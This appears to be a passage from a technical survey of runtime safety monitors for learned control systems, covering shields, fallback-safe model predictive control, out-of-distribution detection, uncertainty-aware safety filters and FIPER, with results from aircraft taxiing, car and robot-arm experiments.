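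In the second version, an alarm means that the system must act now or lose the ability to avoid the violation. This version needs no recorded violations, because engineers derive the unsafe states from equations of motion. Its main drawback is its reliance on those equations, which must describe the vehicle and its surroundings well. The calculation also grows rapidly with the number of quantities in the state. Mao and colleagues consider such methods incompatible with their setting, where the monitor has images but no model of the motion.

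Some designs give up precision for faster computation. A *control barrier function* measures how far the system is from the edge of a safe region, and the controller may use only actions that keep the system inside. Könighofer and colleagues note that simple (affine) barrier functions are easy to compute but must be overly conservative to guarantee safety. A car that used one might slow down in many places where it could have continued safely.

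A *shield* combines the monitor with a fallback. Engineers supply a safety property and a model of the environment, and an algorithm uses them to set up a game between the system and the environment, which the system loses if the property is violated. The shield allows every action after which the system can still guarantee the property, whatever the environment does in the model. If the learned policy chooses any other action, the shield replaces it with a safe one, so nobody has to interpret an alarm.

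In a large environment, the stored table of safe actions can become too big, so Könighofer and some of her colleagues developed a shield that examines only the next few decisions while the system runs. Its computing time has no guaranteed limit, which makes it suitable for systems that can wait for a result but not for a moving car.

When the environment is uncertain, a shield may be unable to rule out a violation. Jansen and colleagues instead compute the probability that each action will keep the system safe, and block actions for which this probability is below a threshold. This requires a Markov model, which gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. For example, if a car near the kerb has a 10 percent chance of leaving the road at each step, the chance that it does so within five steps is 41 percent. The accuracy of the result depends on the probabilities in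 the model, and *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) addresses how to learn such models for monitors.

A safety proof based on a model holds only while the world behaves as the model assumes. Könighofer and colleagues describe a monitor by Fulton and Platzer that restricts a learning system to actions proven safe and also checks for signs that the environment has departed from the model. Once that happens, the monitor may permit actions outside the proven set, because the proof no longer shows which actions are safe.

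## Detecting unfamiliar inputs to check a safety monitor's assumptions

Monitors that forecast violations also rely on assumptions that can fail. Lin and colleagues gave their monitor each car's exact position, but on a real car a learned perception component would have to estimate it. The monitor's forecaster is also a neural network. Fog could cause perception errors, unusual motion could cause forecasting errors, and the monitor might then predict that a car heading for a wall will stay safe. An OOD detector could warn that these components have received unfamiliar inputs, so engineers who switch to predicting violations may still need one.

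### Whether the checks ever end

This dependence leads to an argument that predicting violations only moves the problem:

1. A monitor that predicts violations needs an estimate of the system's state or a forecast of it, which usually comes from a learned component.
2. Learned components can be badly wrong on unfamiliar inputs, so the prediction is reliable only if something confirms that the input is familiar.
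3. The detector that confirms this was also fitted to data, so it can fail on inputs unlike those data.
4. The detector therefore needs a detector of its own, and so on without end.

The argument is right that any chain of checks ends in something nobody checks, but some final components are much safer to rely on than others. For example, a chain that ends in a wheel-speed sensor is easier to defend than one that ends in a neural network's output on a foggy image. Engineers can also reject one of the argument's premises, because some methods, such as adaptive conformal margins, don't require familiar data. These margins adjust only after a forecast has proved wrong, however.

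### A controller that tolerates bounded errors

The controller in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) requires only that perception error stay within a stated bound, so inputs can be unfamiliar. Its fallback doesn't use learned perception.

In *model predictive control* (MPC), a controller plans a short time ahead, using equations of motion to find the commands that best serve its goal without breaking any constraints. It carries out only the first command, then plans again from the new state. Robust MPC also requires the plan to satisfy the constraints under every disturbance within stated limits, such as wind gusts up to a certain strength.

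Engineers have to supply three things:

- *An error bound.* For an aircraft taxiing by camera, the estimated distance from the centreline may be wrong by up to 1.3 metres and the estimated heading by up to 7 degrees. A larger error is a *perception fault*.
- *A fallback measurement.* This is information that stays accurate when the camera fails, such as the aircraft's speed.
- *A recovery set.* These are states in which the system can remain safe using only the fallback measurement. For the aircraft, they are the states in which it has stopped on the runway.

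At every step, the controller computes two plans that begin with the same command. One pursues the task, and the other must reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps despite any disturbances and perception errors within their bounds. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the controller carries out the rest of the recovery plan it computed before the alarm. The aircraft can still follow this plan because it has just carried out the plan's first command.

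The error bound limits how far the aircraft can stray from the centreline in ordinary driving. As a simplified example, suppose the aircraft needs 10 metres to stop. A heading error of 7 degrees could carry it 1.2 metres sideways over that distance, and its position estimate could already be wrong by 1.3 metres. To stay within 6 metres of the centreline, the controller therefore has to keep the estimated position within about 3.5 metres of it. A looser error bound would narrow this range, while a tighter one would make perception faults, and therefore alarms, more frequent.

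Planning the recovery in advance can also keep a drone from landing on a busy road. Sinha and colleagues simulated a drone that had to cross a road and could land on either side if its vision failed. Their controller kept the option of landing on the near side, slowed down, and crossed only after finding a way to land on the far side. A controller that planned its landing only after the failure crash-landed on the road. The controller had a perfect monitor in this test, so the result shows the value of the planning but not of OOD detection.

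### Calibrating the detector on first faults

Sinha and colleagues prove that the system never breaks its constraints if a recovery plan exists at the start and the alarm comes no later than the first perception fault. A monitor that always raised an alarm would meet the second condition, but the aircraft would never reach its destination. The OOD detector must therefore raise the alarm in time without stopping the aircraft too often.

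To set the detector's threshold, engineers record runs for which they know the true state. From each run with a perception fault, they take the detector's score at the moment of the first fault. Frames within a run are correlated, but separate runs can be independent, so taking one score per run lets the engineers use ordinary conformal prediction. Suppose they have 19 such scores and tolerate a 5 percent risk δ of missing a fault. They set the threshold at the lowest of the 19 scores, and any new score at or above it raises an alarm. If the next fault comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of 20 places in the ranking, so it has a 5 percent chance of falling below all the others and escaping detection.

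The general guarantee is slightly looser:

P(no violation during the run) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(N + 1) − D.

N is the number of recorded runs with a fault, and D is the total variation distance between the distributions of conditions at the first fault in the recordings and in use. D is zero if the environments come from the same distribution and the engineers recorded the runs with the same controller, using the true state to trigger the fallback at each fault. Otherwise, a tight bound on D requires further assumptions.

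The guarantee holds even with a poor OOD detector, but a poor detector reduces availability. In the example with 19 scores, a detector that produced random scores would give one above the lowest of the 19 about 95 percent of the time, so the aircraft would stop almost immediately.

The calibration needs more than 19 recorded faults for a total risk of 5 percent, and more than 999 for a risk of one in a thousand. Perception faults should be easier to collect than violations, because the controller can stop the aircraft safely after each one. But collecting enough faults for a guarantee at the level aviation expects for catastrophic failures would still be far from practical.

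### The taxiing experiment

Sinha and colleagues tested the complete system in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. They trained a perception network on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings. The OOD score was the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on images from the same conditions. In about a third of the runs, visibility began to worsen after 13 to 19 seconds because of darkness, rain, snow, motion blur or image noise. In a separate demonstration with rain and no monitor, the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs.

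They calibrated the threshold on 100 runs and tested it on 900 others:

- The share of perception faults that the monitor missed stayed within the theoretical bound at every risk level.
- The false alarm rate was close to zero for tolerated risks as low as 5 percent. A false alarm here meant stopping the aircraft in a run without a perception fault.
- With a tolerated risk of 10 percent, the aircraft never left the runway.
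- In more than 80 percent of the runs in which the fallback stopped the aircraft, it would otherwise have left the runway.

The last result is far better than the rate of useful alarms in the robot-arm study by Haider and colleagues, but the conditions were very different. Many of the weather changes were severe enough to make the perception network's outputs inaccurate for the rest of the run, so errors had time to accumulate. Stopping was also an easy fallback, and an aircraft in flight has no equivalent.

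The test runs came from the same mix of weather as the calibration runs. The result therefore supports the guarantee for the kinds of weather included in the calibration, even though the perception network was never trained on them, but not for other kinds. For nonlinear systems, Sinha and colleagues also propose checking the recovery plan against a sample of possible disturbances and errors, but a sample can miss the worst case.

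With the bound, an alarm indicates that the position estimate may be too inaccurate for the controller to keep the aircraft on the runway, and that a plan for stopping safely is ready. A reconstruction error alone indicates neither. The recipient doesn't have to estimate the time left to respond, because the controller has kept the safe stop available. The alarm still doesn't give the probability of a violation. The guarantee limits missed faults, and the 80 percent figure was measured in one mix of weather. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that some alarms stop an aircraft that would have stayed on the runway, and their controller cannot return to normal operation after an alarm.

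### Treating uncertainty as a failure

Another design steers the robot away from unfamiliar inputs because its learned forecaster is unreliable on them. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) starts with a *world model*, a network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers and predicts how the robot's actions will change those numbers. A safety filter, which works much like a shield, uses these predictions to check whether the robot could still avoid a failure after each proposed action, and substitutes a safer action if not.

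The filter can fail when the world model predicts a plausible but false future. In one example, the training data contained no cars entering a certain forbidden region. The model predicted that a car driving into the region would jump to a safe place, so the filter detected no danger.

Seo and colleagues therefore train an ensemble to predict the next state and measure its disagreement, u. They combine this with the ordinary safety margin, ℓ:

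new margin = min(ℓ, κ(ε − u)),

where ε is the highest acceptable disagreement and κ is a positive scaling factor. If ℓ is 0.5, ε is 1, u is 1.2 and κ is 1, the new margin is −0.2. The filter treats this predicted state as a failure even though the world model places it well away from any known danger. It also avoids states from which every path leads into uncertainty, just as it avoids states from which a collision is inevitable.

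A conformal calculation sets the threshold ε so that familiar trajectories rarely exceed it. This limits false alarms but doesn't limit how often the ensemble agrees on a wrong prediction. In a simulation with a car, the calibrated filter recognised 95 percent of unsafe states and accepted 93 percent of safe ones. When ε was raised by 0.3, the filter recognised only 43 percent of unsafe states. The test suited the method because the training data contained only safe driving, so everything in the forbidden region was both unfamiliar and unsafe.

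In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table gives percentages for 1,000 starting positions. The last column gives the share of the arm's actions that the filter replaced.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Known failures only | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
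| Known failures and ensemble disagreement | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |

Considering disagreement as well as known failures reduced the failure rate from 30 to 20 percent, but the filter intervened about five times as often. The version in the last row, which doesn't separate disagreement from ordinary randomness in the outcome, failed slightly less often but left far more attempts unfinished. A designer who counted only failures would therefore choose the wrong filter for most purposes. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made a Jenga tower collapse, using a real robot arm. The filter that considered disagreement prevented more collapses than the one that considered only known failures.

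This approach requires the robot to control whether it meets unfamiliar situations. An arm can do this by avoiding unusual pushes, but a car has no such control over fog. Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no visual distractions appear during operation. Sinha and colleagues chose a fallback for the taxiing aircraft because nothing it does can restore its perception when the weather changes. Uncertainty-aware filters also have no guarantee for the system as a whole, and Seo and colleagues warn that a separate ensemble may not reflect the world model's true uncertainty.

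### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

An older design starts with a mathematical proof of safety and monitors whether it still applies. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, note that an OOD alarm usually has no direct connection to such a proof. For example, it is unclear how far an unusual image of a stop sign undermines a guarantee that a car won't collide. They therefore list the proof's assumptions, build a monitor that estimates the probability that each one holds, and combine the estimates. The simplest way to combine them is multiplication, so estimates of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72.

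If the proof is correct and describes the real system, the system is safe whenever the assumptions hold, so it is at least as likely to be safe as the assumptions are to hold. It can also remain safe when the assumptions fail, because engineers may not have managed to prove safety for every condition in which the system is safe. Ruchkin and colleagues want assumptions whose failure usually leads to a safety violation, since alarms about harmless failures would be of little use.

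They tested the approach on two simulated systems. An underpowered car had to climb a hill within 110 steps, and an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline. In each case, one monitor checked whether the system's state, or its starting state and sensor noise, lay in the range the proof covered. The other checked whether recent measurements matched the proof's equations of motion. A steeper hill or a stuck fin would violate those equations.

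When the assumptions failed, the car stayed safe in only 18 percent of cases and the underwater vehicle in only 6 percent. Failed assumptions were much more closely linked to danger than unfamiliarity was in the robot-arm study, partly because the researchers chose disturbances that make the task hard. The combined monitor predicted safety with an AUROC of 0.78 for the car, compared with 0.70 and 0.67 for its two parts. For the underwater vehicle, it scored 0.82, only slightly better than the 0.80 of the better single monitor. A method that learned from joint records of both monitors reached 0.92.

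The displayed probabilities were less accurate than these scores suggest. The combined confidence differed from the observed rate of safety by an average of 13 percentage points for the car and 11 for the underwater vehicle. The calculation also treats the assumptions as independent once the combined confidence is known, which may not be true if one event breaks both. Ruchkin and colleagues acknowledge that the monitors' own assumptions could also be checked, and suggest this as a long-term goal.

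### Requiring a second sign of trouble

Many recent robot policies learn from human demonstrations and generate a short sequence of actions at a time. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a failure detector for these policies that raises an alarm only when the input is unfamiliar and the policy is also uncertain about which actions to take.

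FIPER's OOD score compares the outputs of a network with fixed random parameters and a second network trained to imitate it on observations from successful runs. The second network tends to imitate the first poorly on other observations, so a large difference suggests an unfamiliar observation. For the second score, FIPER samples many action sequences from the policy and measures their entropy. A policy that sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right produces two tight clusters and a fairly low entropy. If the policy has no clear plan, its actions are scattered and the entropy is high. FIPER adds up each score over a short window and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds.

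Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks and two real ones (folding a rope and pushing a chair). The table shows how the results depended on whether the alarm required both scores or either one, and on how they set the thresholds.

| Rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Set separately for each time step | 91% | 35% |
| Both scores | Conformal band over the whole run | 72% | 16% |
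| Either score | One conformal value for the whole run | 93% | 57% |
| Either score | Set separately for each time step | 100% | 95% |

Requiring both scores prevented many needless alarms. With thresholds set for each time step and equal weight given to failed and successful runs, FIPER's accuracy averaged 78 percent, compared with 67 percent for the OOD score alone and 74 percent for entropy alone. The gain over entropy came almost entirely from the two real tasks. Adding the OOD score raised accuracy on the chair task from 80 to 96 percent, but it added at most one point on the simulated tasks.

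FIPER has a guarantee against false alarms in familiar successful runs, but it doesn't cover the thresholds that gave the best overall results. No guarantee covers missed failures, because FIPER learns only from successes. FIPER also predicts whether the robot will complete its task, which isn't a safety property. A robot that fails to fold a rope may harm nobody, so engineers would have to test the alarms again on safety violations before relying on them.

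### Three roles for an OOD detector

The same detector can have very different jobs, and each needs different evidence.

| Role | What it has to catch | Evidence needed | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm itself | Coming violations | Alarms precede violations early enough for the fallback, in the conditions of use | A violation without warning |
| A guard on another monitor or controller | Failures of a stated assumption | The system is safe while the assumption holds, few failures go undetected, and the fallback works afterwards | A guarantee that no longer applies, without anyone knowing |
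| A filter for choosing data | Inputs that would improve the model | Retraining on selected inputs helps more than retraining on equally many random ones | Slower improvement |

A detector that checks a safety monitor's assumptions has an easier task than one that has to predict safety violations directly. Engineers can define a failure as a perception error of more than 1.3 metres, measure such errors in recordings and count how often the detector misses them. They must separately show that smaller errors are harmless, through a proof or extensive tests of the controller.

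A guard can also make a system usable before anyone retrains it. Sinha and colleagues trained the taxiing network on 40,000 images but needed only 100 calibration runs to use it in bad weather. The network still couldn't taxi in heavy rain, so the benefit was that the aircraft stopped safely. Engineers would have to improve the network's perception before the aircraft could continue in such rain, and they could start with the flagged images.

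In their 2022 paper on robotics, Sinha and colleagues distinguished three timescales: split-second decisions, whole trips, and a slower one that includes retraining. The paper sets out research questions and doesn't test a method for selecting data. Seo and colleagues suggest using their ensemble's disagreement to decide what a robot should explore next, but leave this for future work. Using alarms to select training data is attractive because nobody has to act on them within seconds and a false alarm only adds some labelling. It still requires a useful score. For example, labelling the ordinary images that the runway OOD monitor rejected would have uncovered hardly more mistakes than labelling random ones.

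### When both monitors share a blind spot

An OOD detector works best as a guard if it detects the failures that the other monitor misses. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 percent of dangerous situations, and the system falls back if either raises an alarm. If their misses are independent, both miss 1 percent of dangerous situations. If both always miss the same 5 percent and their other misses are independent, both miss 5.3 percent. A third monitor that also missed those situations would reduce this only to about 5.0 percent. A system that required both alarms, as FIPER does, would do worse, missing 19 percent if the misses were independent.

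Two monitors are likely to miss the same problems when they use the same sensor, training data or features. Römer and colleagues based FIPER's OOD score on the policy's own image encoder because an unusual feature that affects the policy is more relevant than an unusual pixel. But if the encoder discards the difference between an empty floor and a glass panel, neither the policy nor the detector can respond to the glass. The taxiing system uses a separate autoencoder, but both it and the perception network were trained on images of clear mornings and use the same camera. The autoencoder might easily reconstruct a familiar runway marking that caused an error in the perception network.

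Calibration can reveal such a blind spot if the recordings include faults that fall in it. Those faults would have low OOD scores and would lower the alarm threshold, so the aircraft would stop much more often, including on ordinary runs. Engineers would notice the loss of availability and could look for a better detector. Without such faults in the recordings, the threshold stays high and the calculated risk is too low.

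Protection then has to come from parts of the system that don't share the weakness. For example, comparing the camera's position estimate with satellite positioning could expose an error, and a lower speed would leave more time for another sensor to detect it. A recovery plan that needs only the aircraft's speed still works after the camera fails, but something has to trigger it. If every monitor misses the fault, the aircraft continues with a wrong position estimate.
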